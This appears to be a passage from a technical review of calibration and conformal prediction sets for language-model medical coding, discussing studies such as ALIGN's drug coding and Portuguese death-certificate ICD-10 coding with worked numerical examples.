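Post-training does not always damage calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a form of post-training that improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Poorly calibrated models can also be underconfident rather than overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models without post-training were well calibrated at all sizes when they answered directly, but that chat models reasoning step by step were underconfident on one set of mathematics problems and overconfident on another. The direction also reversed between tasks in a study of drug labels and radiology reports, discussed later. Calibration therefore needs to be measured for each model and task, although one drug-coding system in the next section relied on good calibration without measuring it.

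### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The final answer letter then usually follows from the reasoning, so its probability can be close to 1 even if the reasoning went wrong early on. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore separates confidence before reasoning, which estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, from confidence after reasoning, which estimates how likely this particular answer is to be right.

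*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured how reasoning affects calibration in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning made the answer's probability less well calibrated in most settings, in one case raising the calibration error from 0.047 to 0.200. It made agreement between samples better calibrated in all 16 settings that allowed a comparison. Of the three measures tested, the answer's probability was the best calibrated in 13 of 16 settings without reasoning, while agreement between samples was the best in 13 of 16 with reasoning.

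More reasoning does not necessarily improve calibration. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), the calibration error of OpenAI's o3-mini was 7 percentage points higher at its high reasoning setting than at its low one, while Claude's increased by 2 points. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, and found that longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models got 48.7% of the judgements right, while a system that could search for evidence got 89.3%. Judging experts' confidence differs from medical coding, but the result suggests that letting a model search the classification's index might help more than extra reasoning.

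The reasoning text can contain useful signs of doubt. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, questions and uses of "Wait" in the reasoning of two models. They trained a simple regression on 40% of the questions in their dataset to predict from these counts whether an answer was right. On common medical specialties, the regression was nearly as good as sampling ten answers and needed only one run. Its advantage was smaller for one of the models on less common specialties.

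For a coding system, the evidence favours either asking for the letter immediately and reading its probability, or letting the model reason and repeating the whole run several times. Reading the letter's probability after the model has reasoned only once is the riskiest of the three options.

### When every answer gets 99%

An invented example shows how overconfidence affects the sets. A model chooses from ten candidate codes, and the right code is always among them. On every record, it gives its first choice a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine, but its first choice is right only 85% of the time.

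A hospital has 199 calibration records. On 169 of them the first choice is right, so the score is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. On the other 30, the right code has a probability of about 0.0011 and the score is about 0.9989. With the simple score from the previous section, the results are:

| Alpha | Rank | Cut-off score | Lowest probability kept | Codes in every set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 180 | 0.9989 | 0.0011 | 10 | 100% |
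| 0.20 | 160 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 85% |

Both rows meet their coverage target. At an alpha of 0.10, the first choices alone fall short of 90%, and the model's output doesn't indicate which other code to add, so the method adds every code. At 0.20, the first choice is enough. Moving alpha from 0.15 to 0.16 shortens every list from ten codes to one. No setting gives short lists to clear records and longer lists to ambiguous ones, so a hospital that sends long lists for review would review either every record or none.

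Real models rarely divide the last 1% equally. If the right code usually got the largest part of it, the lists could be shorter. Their length would then depend on tiny probabilities that the provider may round off or leave out.

### Ranking matters more than calibration

Suppose a second model is also right 85% of the time. On 70% of records, it gives its first choice a probability of 0.999, and that choice is always right. On the other 30%, it gives its first choice 0.90 and its second choice 0.08, and each is right half the time. This model is overconfident too, with an average confidence of about 97%.

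At an alpha of 0.10, though, the 180th score is 0.92, so the method keeps codes with a probability of at least 0.08. The clear records get one code and the doubtful ones get two. The second model produces useful lists because it is less confident on the records it gets wrong and ranks the right code second on those records.

A common measure of the first ability is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second has 0.91. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated model can still have a high AUROC.

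Testoni and Calixto found that Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of their ten open models, had the highest AUROC but was among the worst calibrated when confidence was measured by agreement among samples. In obstetrics and gynaecology it answered only about 51% of questions correctly, yet its confidence scores separated right from wrong answers better than any other model's. Some larger models were more accurate but gave high confidence to their few mistakes.

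Improving calibration can make the ranking of answers by confidence worse. Tian and colleagues asked Claude 1 for four guesses with stated probabilities on science questions. This reduced the calibration error from 0.216 to 0.151, but a measure of how well confidence picked out the accurate answers also fell, from 0.786 to 0.667. For GPT-4, the same change cut the calibration error by three quarters and left that measure almost unchanged.

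With weak models, both letter probabilities and scores based on samples may rank answers poorly. In Yang and Liu's tests, the average AUROC on MedQA medical exam questions was about 0.60 with either method. Better calibration would not have helped much, because the scores contained little information about which answers were wrong.

### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for overconfidence. The user divides all of the model's raw scores by one number, T, before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The user chooses the T that brings confidence closest to accuracy on records with known codes.

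Sometimes this works very well. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected their chat model with a T of 2.5, and the same value worked on three different sets of questions. But the right value can vary a lot between tasks. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, which scaled stated confidence rather than token probabilities, Qwen2.5-7B needed a T of 0.97 for school science questions and 8.94 for common misconceptions. A value that a hospital chooses for drug names may therefore not suit causes of death.

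Temperature scaling never changes the order of the codes for a record, so it cannot correct a wrong first choice. It also gives identical probabilities to records that the model scored identically. In the first invented example, a temperature of about 1.73 would turn every 0.99 into 0.85. The model would then be perfectly calibrated, but the sets would still contain ten codes at an alpha of 0.10 and one at 0.20.

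Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested how temperature scaling affects prediction sets for image classifiers. They set alpha to 0.10, repeated each test on 100 random data splits, and chose the temperature T on images not used to set the conformal cut-off. The table gives the average number of labels per set for two of their six cases. RAPS is the version of the cumulative score that discourages large sets.

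| Images and model | T | Simple score | Cumulative score | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 before, 1.92 after | 6.34 before, 11.1 after | 2.71 before, 4.30 after |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 before, 1.57 after | 5.31 before, 9.14 after | 2.88 before, 4.96 after |

Coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the target throughout. Better calibration hardly affected the simple score but made the cumulative sets much longer. With flatter probabilities, it takes more labels for the running total to reach a given level, and the cut-off did not fall enough to compensate. But the cumulative score's coverage became more even across classes. For ResNet50, the average gap from 90% coverage among the worst 5% of classes fell from 12.6 to 9.0 points.

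*LATA* (2026) found the same pattern in models that interpret medical images. Changing the temperature between 0.6 and 1.4 had little effect on sets built with the simple score, but higher temperatures made sets built with the cumulative score larger. Neither study tested language models on medical codes, but the scores are calculated the same way.

A coding department that uses the simple score therefore has little reason to scale the temperature just to improve its sets, but it may want to if coders will see the probabilities. It should then choose T on separate records and apply the same T to the calibration records and all new ones.

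### Two tests on medical exam questions

Testoni and Calixto built prediction sets from samples. They used four-option questions from six common specialties, with 145 test questions and 320 calibration questions per specialty. Three 70-billion-parameter models answered every question 20 times, with the options in a different order each time. An option's score was 1 minus its share of the answers, and the target coverage was 90%.

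| Model | Most frequent answer right | Coverage | Average options | Lowest coverage in a specialty | Highest coverage in a specialty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.7% | 85.5% | 1.08 | 83.3%, infectious diseases | 89.7%, obstetrics and gynaecology |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 89.7% | 93.8% | 1.18 | 91.0%, gastroenterology | 96.6%, paediatrics |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.9% | 90.1% | 1.40 | 86.2%, infectious diseases | 92.4%, cardiology and paediatrics |

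Llama's coverage is too low to be explained by chance, which moves measured coverage by only about one percentage point with about 870 test questions. The paper attributes the shortfall to overconfidence and poor generalization from the calibration questions. Overconfidence cannot be the cause by itself, because the guarantee also holds for overconfident models. Ties between scores are common with only 20 samples, but they can only raise coverage, so they don't explain the shortfall either. A likelier explanation is that the calibration and test questions differed in a way that affected Llama more than the other models.

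The differences between specialties are harder to interpret. With 145 questions, measured coverage varies by about 2.5 points by chance, so that could explain OpenBioLLM's 86.2% coverage for infectious diseases. The low coverage also couldn't be detected from the size of the sets, which averaged 1.40 options for that specialty, the same as for the model overall.

Sampling can also miss the right answer entirely. In the study, none of Llama's 20 samples contained the right answer on 4.6% of questions. An option that never appears gets the worst possible score, 1. For 98% coverage with this model, the cut-off would probably also be 1, and every set would contain all four options.

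Machcha and colleagues used letter probabilities instead. They tested models on about 1,000 questions from MedQA, with five options each, and about 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. They used 30% of each collection for calibration and set alpha to 0.10. The figures below are for MedQA, using prompts with four similar worked examples and sets built with the simple score.

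| Model | Accuracy, direct answer | Average options | Accuracy, step-by-step prompt | Average options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.6% | 2.21 | 83.6% | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 72.1% | 2.45 | 71.8% | 5.00 |
| phi-4 | 70.5% | 2.08 | 69.9% | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 2.44 | 68.8% | 2.53 |

For the two GPT models, the step-by-step prompt barely changed accuracy but doubled the size of the sets. GPT-4o's sets contained every option for every question. With the cumulative score, GPT-4.1's average set shrank instead, from 4.38 options to 2.37. The questions were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain such large changes.

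The paper does not explain this result, which resembles that of the invented model that always gives 99%. If the right letter had almost no probability whenever GPT-4.1 was wrong, or was missing from the short list that OpenAI returned, the cut-off would let in nearly every option. The open models may have avoided this problem because they did not really reason, since the prompt told them both to reason step by step and to output only the option.

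The tables in this study give accuracy and set size but not coverage, which makes failures harder to notice. In one setting with AMBOSS questions, Gemma 3 27B was right 18% of the time and its sets averaged exactly one option. If each set held only the model's top answer, coverage was 18%, not 90%, so something probably went wrong in that run.

When the models answered directly, removing information did make the sets larger. For GPT-4.1 without worked examples, removing the most important fact from each MedQA question lowered accuracy from 82% to 69% and increased the average set size from 1.94 options to 2.65. A coding department could run a similar test by deleting the route, such as "eye drops", from drug records with known codes. If the sets do not get larger, their size is a poor guide to which records a person should review.

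## What did studies on drug names and death certificates find?

Two studies used token probabilities to find doubtful cases in real coding data. ALIGN, a coding system from November 2024, assigned ATC codes to drug names and MedDRA codes to medical histories from clinical trials. In *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026) assigned ICD-10 codes to the underlying cause of death in Portugal. ALIGN's developers described how to add conformal prediction but gave no results for it. The Portuguese team built prediction sets, most of which contained a single code.

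### How ALIGN codes a drug name

Drug companies would like to reuse patient data from old trials, but the records often lack standard codes or use them inconsistently. ALIGN's developers tested the system on entries that human coders had already coded, taken from the records of 22 rheumatoid arthritis and lupus trials. Companies had shared these records through the industry group TransCelerate.

For each drug, ALIGN works through five steps:

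1. The language model writes a short note on the drug: what it treats, what it does, what it contains and how patients take it.
2. Three sources propose codes. The model suggests some from its own knowledge, given the dose and route. A keyword search and a search by meaning each retrieve ATC entries, from which the model picks likely codes.
3. The model compares each proposed code with the note and answers 1 if the two fit together and 0 if they do not. The developers call this an entailment check. Codes that get a 0 drop out.
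4. The model reasons step by step about the remaining codes.
5. The model gets a lettered question with up to five codes and "None" as the last option. It answers with one letter, and the system reads the probability of every letter.

To decide which drugs a person should check, ALIGN calculates the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread:

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + ...)

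The entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when two options have 0.5 each. In the earlier acetylcysteine example, it is about 1.67 for the record without a route and 0.29 for the eye drops, counting the leftover probability as one option. The drugs with the highest entropy go to a human coder. Unlike conformal prediction, this method needs no coded records, but it also doesn't control the error rate.

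The model's own suggestions supplied 83% of the right codes in the arthritis trials and 81% in the lupus trials. The search by meaning supplied 14% and 16%, and the keyword search less than 3%. The entailment check removed about a third of the codes that the model and the search by meaning proposed, and about half of those from the keyword search. The developers credit the check with making ALIGN more precise, but their breakdown doesn't show how many right codes the check removed.

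### Accuracy by level and by drug

The table shows the percentage of drugs in the arthritis trials that received the right code at each ATC level. The developers used two OpenAI models that newer models have since replaced.

| Model and method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, step-by-step prompt | 87.6 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, search then choose | 81.8 | 76.4 | 72.2 | 65.3 |
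| GPT-4o-mini, ALIGN | 85.9 | 80.4 | 77.6 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 90.3 | 85.7 | 80.0 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o, search then choose | 84.9 | 79.9 | 75.3 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o, ALIGN | 88.2 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 77.5 |

ALIGN helped most at level 4, where the right code often depends on the dose and route. At level 1, a simple step-by-step prompt did slightly better than ALIGN. ALIGN's lead over that prompt at level 4 was 21 points with GPT-4o-mini but only 4 points with GPT-4o, so a current model may gain even less from ALIGN's extra steps. The tests stopped at level 4, so they don't show how often ALIGN would find the full code for the substance.

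Each distinct combination of drug and route counts once in these percentages, however often it appears in the records. The developers also split the drugs into common ones, which make up 80% of all occurrences, and uncommon ones. The last column below is an estimate of ALIGN's accuracy per record at level 4, with the two groups weighted by 80% and 20%.

| Model and trials | Common drugs | Uncommon drugs | All distinct drugs | Estimate per record |
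|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, arthritis | 89.0 | 70.0 | 72.2 | 85 |
| GPT-4o-mini, lupus | 86.1 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 83 |
| GPT-4o, arthritis | 88.9 | 76.3 | 77.5 | 86 |
| GPT-4o, lupus | 90.0 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 88 |

The estimate assumes that, within each group, ALIGN does equally well on frequent and infrequent drugs. The figure for distinct drugs is the relevant one for a team that codes each name once and reuses the answer. The estimate per record better reflects the quality of the finished dataset. GPT-4o cost about $0.02 per code, almost 30 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, and most of its advantage was on uncommon drugs.

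Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong because the existing codes were inconsistent or incorrect. The developers found the contraceptive Anovlar under three different ATC codes in a single study, all for the same route of administration. They also found methotrexate, a drug for cancer and immune disease, coded as a gynaecological product.

The extra steps did not help with medical histories. With GPT-4o-mini on the arthritis trials, ALIGN found the right MedDRA organ class for 96.2% of entries and the right code two levels down for 86.7%. Searching and then choosing gave 96.5% and 87.2%. The developers explain that matching a history to MedDRA depends mostly on meaning, which search already handles well. They tested only the top three of MedDRA's five levels, which leaves out preferred terms.

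### Sending 30% of drugs to a person

ALIGN's developers simulated handing the drugs with the highest entropy to human coders. With GPT-4o-mini, handing over about 30% of the drugs raised accuracy by 17 points, to about 90%. They assumed that the human coders were always right.

The 90% therefore describes people and software together. If 30 of every 100 drugs are right because a person coded them, 60 of the other 70 must be right to reach 90. That is an accuracy of about 86% for the codes that nobody checked, or one error in seven. Starting from an accuracy of 73%, the full count for 100 drugs is:

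| | Sent to a person | Accepted automatically | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN's code right | 13 | 60 | 73 |
| ALIGN's code wrong | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Choosing drugs by entropy accounted for about half of the 17-point gain in accuracy. Having people code 30 drugs chosen at random would have produced the other half, leaving about 19 errors instead of 10, for a combined accuracy of 81%.

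Real coders would lower the combined accuracy. It would be 87% if they were right on 90% of the drugs they received, and 84% if they were right on 80%. The high-entropy drugs are also likely to include the ones people find hard. Human coders had already disagreed about Anovlar, and the Norwegian safety officers described earlier matched the reference on only 36% of ambiguous reports.

ALIGN's developers treat the letter probabilities as well calibrated, citing Kadavath and colleagues and Tian and colleagues. Both papers give little support for this use, because they found that training a model for chat can damage its calibration. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are both chat models, and ALIGN reads the letter probabilities after a single round of reasoning, the riskiest of the options compared earlier.

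The deferral test depends only on the order of the entropies, so it supports using ALIGN's scores to rank drugs for review but doesn't show that they are calibrated.

### How the candidate list limits coverage

ALIGN's supplement explains how to turn its scores into prediction sets using split conformal prediction with the simple score. It says the sets will be small for confident answers and larger for doubtful ones, but it doesn't report measured coverage or set sizes.

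Its example of a coverage target is 95%. ALIGN's own results rule this out for level 4 ATC codes, because the right code is often not among the lettered options:

| Model and trials | Right code among the options | First choice right | Share of errors with the right code missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, arthritis | 79.2% | 72.2% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini, lupus | 77.9% | 73.3% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, arthritis | 82.3% | 77.5% | 79% |
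| GPT-4o, lupus | 84.3% | 81.0% | 83% |

A prediction set can include only codes that were among these options. Returning every option for every drug would give 79.2% coverage with GPT-4o-mini on the arthritis trials. A cut-off can only remove options, so no cut-off can raise coverage to 90%.

Conformal prediction's guarantee, which applies to any model, can still hold when the right code is often missing from the options. Suppose a team has 999 calibration records and sets alpha at 0.10, so that the cut-off is the 900th lowest score. The right code is missing from the options for about 208 of the records. It has a probability of 0 there, so each of those records gets the worst possible score, 1. Only about 791 records have a lower score, so the 900th lowest score is also 1. The minimum probability for including a code is then 0, and the method returns every code in the classification, which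 meets the guarantee but is useless. If the software can show only the lettered options, the guarantee fails.

A team could accidentally hide the problem by dropping the calibration records whose right code was missing from the options. The cut-off would look reasonable and the sets would be short, but they would reach 90% coverage only for drugs whose right code was an option. Those were 79.2% of all drugs, so overall coverage would be about 0.90 × 79.2%, or 71%.

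In at least three quarters of ALIGN's errors, the correct code was missing from the options, so a coder reviewing only those options could not pick it. Coders would therefore need to be able to search the whole classification to reach the simulated 90% after deferral.

Common drugs come closer to the target of 90% coverage. With GPT-4o-mini, the right code was among the options for 91.4% of common drugs in the arthritis trials and 92.7% in the lupus trials, so 90% coverage is possible, but the sets would have to include nearly every option. For medical histories in the arthritis trials, the options included the right organ class 97.3% of the time and the right code at the third MedDRA level 88.1% of the time.

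A better search or a longer list of options would raise the limit. A team could also treat "None" as the right answer whenever the right code is missing, and use its probability in calibration. Any set that included "None" would go to a coder. The guarantee would then be that 90% of sets contain the right code, or "None" if that code was not an option. This helps only if the model gives "None" a high probability when it applies, and Kadavath's team found that models choose such an option too rarely. If that is true here, almost every set will include "None".

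Coding level by level has a similar weakness. Chen, Gamble and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments*, treat ATC coding of Ontario prescription records as a hierarchical task. If such a system commits to one branch at each level, a wrong choice at the top rules out the right code. With a hypothetical accuracy of 95% at each of four levels, it would reach the right level 4 code only 81% of the time. Keeping several branches open at each level would make it less likely to lose the right code. Chen and colleagues run their models locally for privacy, which also avoids relying on providers that withhold token probabilities.

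### Death certificates in Portugal

A Portuguese death certificate has up to four fields for the chain of events that led to death and an optional part for other conditions. Human coders read it and assign one ICD-10 code for the underlying cause. Coutinho and colleagues had 843,103 certificates from 2014 to mid-2021, with 3,644 different codes. They used about 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and ran a separate test on 57,089 certificates from the last six months of 2021.

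The models also received the person's age and gender, and any autopsy report or clinical bulletin. Some records included notes that the study attributes in one place to medical coders and in another to the health professionals who filled in the reports. If coders wrote some of these notes while choosing the code, the models had information that would not be available for a new certificate.

Privacy rules required the team to run everything on its own servers, so it chose small models. It compared the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 with BERTimbau-Large, a Portuguese model of an older type with 335 million parameters. Some versions worked as classifiers, which give every code a probability directly. Another version of Llama wrote out the title of the code, such as the name of a disease. At each step, a technique called constrained decoding allowed only tokens that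 could continue a valid title, so the model could not invent a code.

| Model | Chapter right | Block right | Full code right | Macro-F1, full code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTimbau-Large, classifier | 92.4% | 85.6% | 80.8% | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, extra training on certificates, classifier | 92.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, classifier | 92.3% | 85.5% | 80.6% | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, extra training on certificates, constrained decoding | 92.5% | 85.7% | 80.6% | 20.0 |

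A chapter is a broad group of diseases, and a block here is the three-character code before the decimal point. Macro-F1, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100, averages the F1 score over all codes, so a code with five deaths counts as much as one with 5,000. A macro-F1 of about 20 alongside an accuracy of about 81% means the models did well on frequent causes and poorly on most of the rare ones.

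The version with constrained decoding, which the team preferred, was right on 90.7% of cancer deaths and 78.4% of circulatory deaths, which together make up more than half of the data. Its accuracy was only 44.1% for external causes, such as accidents, and 52.9% for people under 25. The two low figures may be related, since external causes account for a larger share of deaths among the young. In many of the most frequent errors, the model confused codes within the same block, particularly codes ending in 9, which often mean the certificate did not specify the condition further.

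### Turning ten answers into probabilities

Unlike a classifier, a model that writes out titles does not give a probability for each of the 3,644 codes. To obtain probabilities, Coutinho and colleagues had the model write ten titles independently for each certificate. They averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each title, divided the averages by a temperature of 0.01 and converted the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Codes whose titles were not among the ten got a probability of 0.

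A temperature of 0.01 greatly magnifies small differences. Suppose the ten answers contain two 20-token titles, one with an average token probability (geometric mean) of 0.95 and the other with an average of 0.90.

| Calculation | First title | Second title |
|---|---|---|
| Average, temperature 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Total probability of each title | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Average, temperature 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

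Averaging over tokens removes most of the difference between the titles, so some sharpening is reasonable. For titles of 20 tokens, a temperature of 0.05 would restore the ratio of their total probabilities. A temperature of 0.01 raises that ratio to the fifth power, so a lead of three to one becomes more than 200 to one. Coders should therefore not read a figure such as 99.6% as the chance that the code is right.

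In *CPTCoder*, a system for coding billed procedures, Wang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by adding each procedure code to the model's vocabulary as a single token. They also have the model produce several answers under constrained decoding, but they weight each answer by the total probability of its code tokens. A code's confidence is the combined weight of the answers that include it. The system shows coders the codes in order of confidence and leaves the final choice to them.

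With the Portuguese method, if all ten answers give the same title, that title's code gets a probability of 1 and every other code gets 0. The certificate then has a single-code set at any cut-off score below 1, even if all ten answers are wrong.

### Prediction sets at 90% coverage

Coutinho and colleagues followed the tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates, set alpha at 0.10, and got a single code for the large majority of certificates. They tested a Llama classifier and the version with constrained decoding, and the two gave sets of similar size at the same coverage. Anyone who already has a good classifier therefore has little reason to replace it with a text-generating model just to get prediction sets.

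Accuracy limits how many sets can hold only one code. With constrained decoding, the most probable code was right for 80.6% of certificates. To reach 90% coverage, the sets must also include the right code for another 9.4% of certificates, where it was not the most probable. At least that share of the 84,292 test certificates, or about 7,900, must therefore have had a set with more than one code. The actual number was probably higher, because some longer sets contain an unnecessary second code and others still miss the right one.

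The team chose an alpha of 0.10 because lower values made the sets much larger, as one would expect from a model that gets rare causes wrong so often. The sets can reach 90% coverage by adding a second or third code to some certificates. Reaching 95% requires including the right code in half of the remaining cases, where the model ranked it low or did not produce it at all.

With constrained decoding, the ten answers are a candidate list with the same limit as ALIGN's options. If the right code were missing from the ten answers for 6% of certificates, an alpha of 0.05 would lower the minimum probability to 0, and every set would contain all 3,644 codes. A classifier gives every code at least a small probability, so its sets would grow more gradually.

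Short sets are a practical reason to choose 0.10, but they don't show that an error rate of 10% is acceptable. The main dataset has about 112,000 certificates for each year. At 90% coverage, the sets for about 11,000 of them would not include the right code. Where such a set has only one code, the coder would see a plausible code and no sign of doubt.

Portugal's Directorate-General of Health is considering two ways to use the model: producing approximate mortality statistics directly, and suggesting codes that human coders approve or change. Coders who tried prototypes said the suggestions were easy to use and made their work more efficient. The study did not measure how much time they saved or how often they accepted a wrong suggestion.

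### Certificates from late 2021

The certificates in the main test came from the same years as the training data. Certificates from the last six months of 2021 were a more realistic test, because a model in daily use codes deaths that happened after its training. The percentages below are for the version with constrained decoding.

| Level | Main test | Late 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | 92.5 | 89.4 |
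| Block | 85.7 | 80.2 |
| Full code | 80.6 | 74.7 |
| Full code, cancers | 90.7 | 88.4 |
| Full code, circulatory diseases | 78.4 | 69.6 |

The share of wrong full codes rose from 19.4% to 25.3%, a relative increase of 30%. For circulatory diseases, the largest group, errors rose by about 40%. Coutinho and colleagues call the drop in accuracy slight and conclude that the model still generalizes well, which seems too generous for the full codes.

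New codes explain almost none of the drop. The team had left out 71 certificates whose codes did not occur in the main dataset. The model got just one of the 71 right, but adding them back lowered accuracy only to 74.6%. Accuracy at the chapter level also fell by about 3 points, so the problem was not limited to fine distinctions between similar codes. The study does not identify the cause. The pandemic may have changed what people died of or how doctors filled in certificates, and coding practice may have changed too.

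The study doesn't report coverage for late 2021, but the lower accuracy suggests that it was below 90%. On the main test, the longer sets must have included the correct code for about 48% of the certificates on which the first choice was wrong. As a rough estimate, coverage in late 2021 would have been about 87% if the longer sets corrected the same share of these errors, or about 84% if they corrected the same number per 100 certificates. With 57,089 coded certificates, the team could measure coverage to within a fraction of a percentage point, and an office should make this check before relying on such sets.

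Weekly totals were more accurate than individual codes. The researchers estimated the share of deaths from four groups of causes, including COVID-19 and ischaemic heart disease, by adding up the model's probabilities over all certificates. The estimates were close to the human counts, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The model missed very few COVID-19 deaths, even though the disease first appeared in the data in 2020, but it wrongly assigned the code to some other respiratory deaths towards the end of 2021. Adding up probabilities was only slightly more accurate than counting the top codes. One reason may be the temperature of 0.01, which pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 and so makes their sums almost the same as counts.

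Regular retraining can limit this kind of decline. Coutinho and colleagues describe a French system for deaths in 2018 and 2019 that sent the certificates with the lowest confidence to human coders, then retrained the model on their answers. A conformal version would need a new cut-off after each retraining. It would also need calibration certificates drawn from all recent deaths, because those sent to human coders would be harder than average.

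### Tests on related tasks

Researchers have also applied conformal methods to tasks close to coding. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) had language models find medical terms in text, often a step before coding. GPT-4.1 extracted terms from 1,000 US drug labels, and both GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick extracted them from 100 chest X-ray reports. The researchers used the averaged token probability described earlier as the confidence score.

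GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of the drug labels, meaning its terms were right more often than expected from its scores. It was overconfident on the sections about use in children, where only 74.3% of the terms were correct. On the X-ray reports, both models were overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.147 for GPT-4.1 and 0.085 for Llama.

Shrestha and Kim attribute the difference to the documents, since labels follow a standard format and X-ray reports use terse shorthand. Their grading may also have contributed. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, checked the drug label terms against the label and approved 97.7% of them. On the X-ray reports, a term counted as right only if its wording and category exactly matched a physician's annotation. A stricter standard lowers measured accuracy, so the same confidence looks too high.

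The study looked for a confidence threshold above which at most 10% of the accepted terms would be wrong, rather than building sets of possible answers. On the X-ray reports, about 80% of Llama's terms passed the threshold but only about 41% of GPT-4.1's did, although the two models were about equally good at finding terms. Llama's confidence scores separated right terms from wrong ones better. Neither model quite met the target on the test data, where about 87% of the accepted terms were right.

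*THCM-CAL* (2025) built conformal sets of ICD codes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV hospital records, but as part of a system for predicting clinical risk. Coverage on MIMIC-III was 90.1% for the full system and 89.8% and 89.4% for two reduced versions. The paper presents these figures as evidence that the removed parts help. But split conformal prediction should reach about 90% coverage with any model, so small differences in coverage are weak evidence of model quality. The sets have an average "width" of 0.109 on MIMIC-III, which can't be the number of codes per patient, so a coding department can't use it to tell how long the lists would be.

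## When are several codes a better answer than one?

Several codes are a better answer than one when more than one code fits the record and somebody can find out which is right. If the record and the coding rules already determine the code, a longer list only gives the coder more to read and more chances to pick a wrong code. The finished record usually needs a single code, so the list is meant to help whoever chooses it.

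The length of a list doesn't show why it is long. There are four common causes, and each needs a different response.

| Cause | Example | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record omits a deciding fact | "Prednisolone" with no route | The list shrinks when someone adds the fact | Ask for the fact |
| The rules allow several codes, or coders apply them differently | A contraceptive with three codes in one study | Coders with the full record still choose different codes | Settle the rule |
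| The model does not know the term | A rare herbal medicine | An expert rejects every code on the list | Send it to an expert |
| The scores carry little information | Nearly every drug gets ten codes | Clear records get lists as long as ambiguous ones | Improve the scores |

A coding department should check for uninformative scores first, because they make list length useless for finding the other problems. It can use the test described earlier, which deletes a deciding fact such as the route. If the lists do not get longer, the department needs a better way of scoring the codes, because sending all the long lists to reviewers would only move the work back to people.

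### Asking for a missing fact

When a fact is missing, the codes on the list often suggest what to ask, as the route-specific codes for prednisolone do. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) gives a similar example from breast cancer, where treatment depends partly on a protein called HER2. One patient's prediction set contained a subtype with low HER2, a subtype without it and "indeterminate", so the doctors could see that they needed another HER2 test before choosing a treatment.

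Across four tasks in that study, the sets contained the right label for 79.7% of the samples where the model's top answer was wrong. That share depends heavily on how large the sets are.

A prediction set can be short even when a record has many gaps. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) classified patients with Parkinson's disease and similar disorders. The median record lacked 75.6% of the entries the model could use, yet the sets included the recorded diagnosis for 93% of patients and averaged 1.8 diagnoses. A more cautious version included it for about 99% and averaged 2.3. The researchers also scored each record by how much information it lacked. They did not use this score to build the sets, so they could use it afterwards to see how the sets varied with missing information. A coding department could do the same by counting blank fields for route, dose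 and reason for treatment.

Letting a language model decide when to ask is less reliable. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) showed three models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence in each of 50 synthetic patient cases. At each level, the model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 combinations of case and evidence level. Even with all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half of the cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 6% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 2%.

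Yang and Wu also compared the facts that Qwen requested with facts picked at random from the same case. Qwen gave the right diagnosis in 43.8% of situations after a requested fact and 38.1% after a random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Requested facts seemed to make it more likely to commit to a diagnosis (67.6% against 57.1%), although that result was borderline. When it committed, it was right about equally often (65% after requested facts and 67% after random ones).

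In medical coding, many of the questions can come from the classification. A department can look up which codes often appear together on its lists, write down the fact that distinguishes them, and set the system to prompt for that fact. The coder then doesn't depend on the model to detect what is missing.

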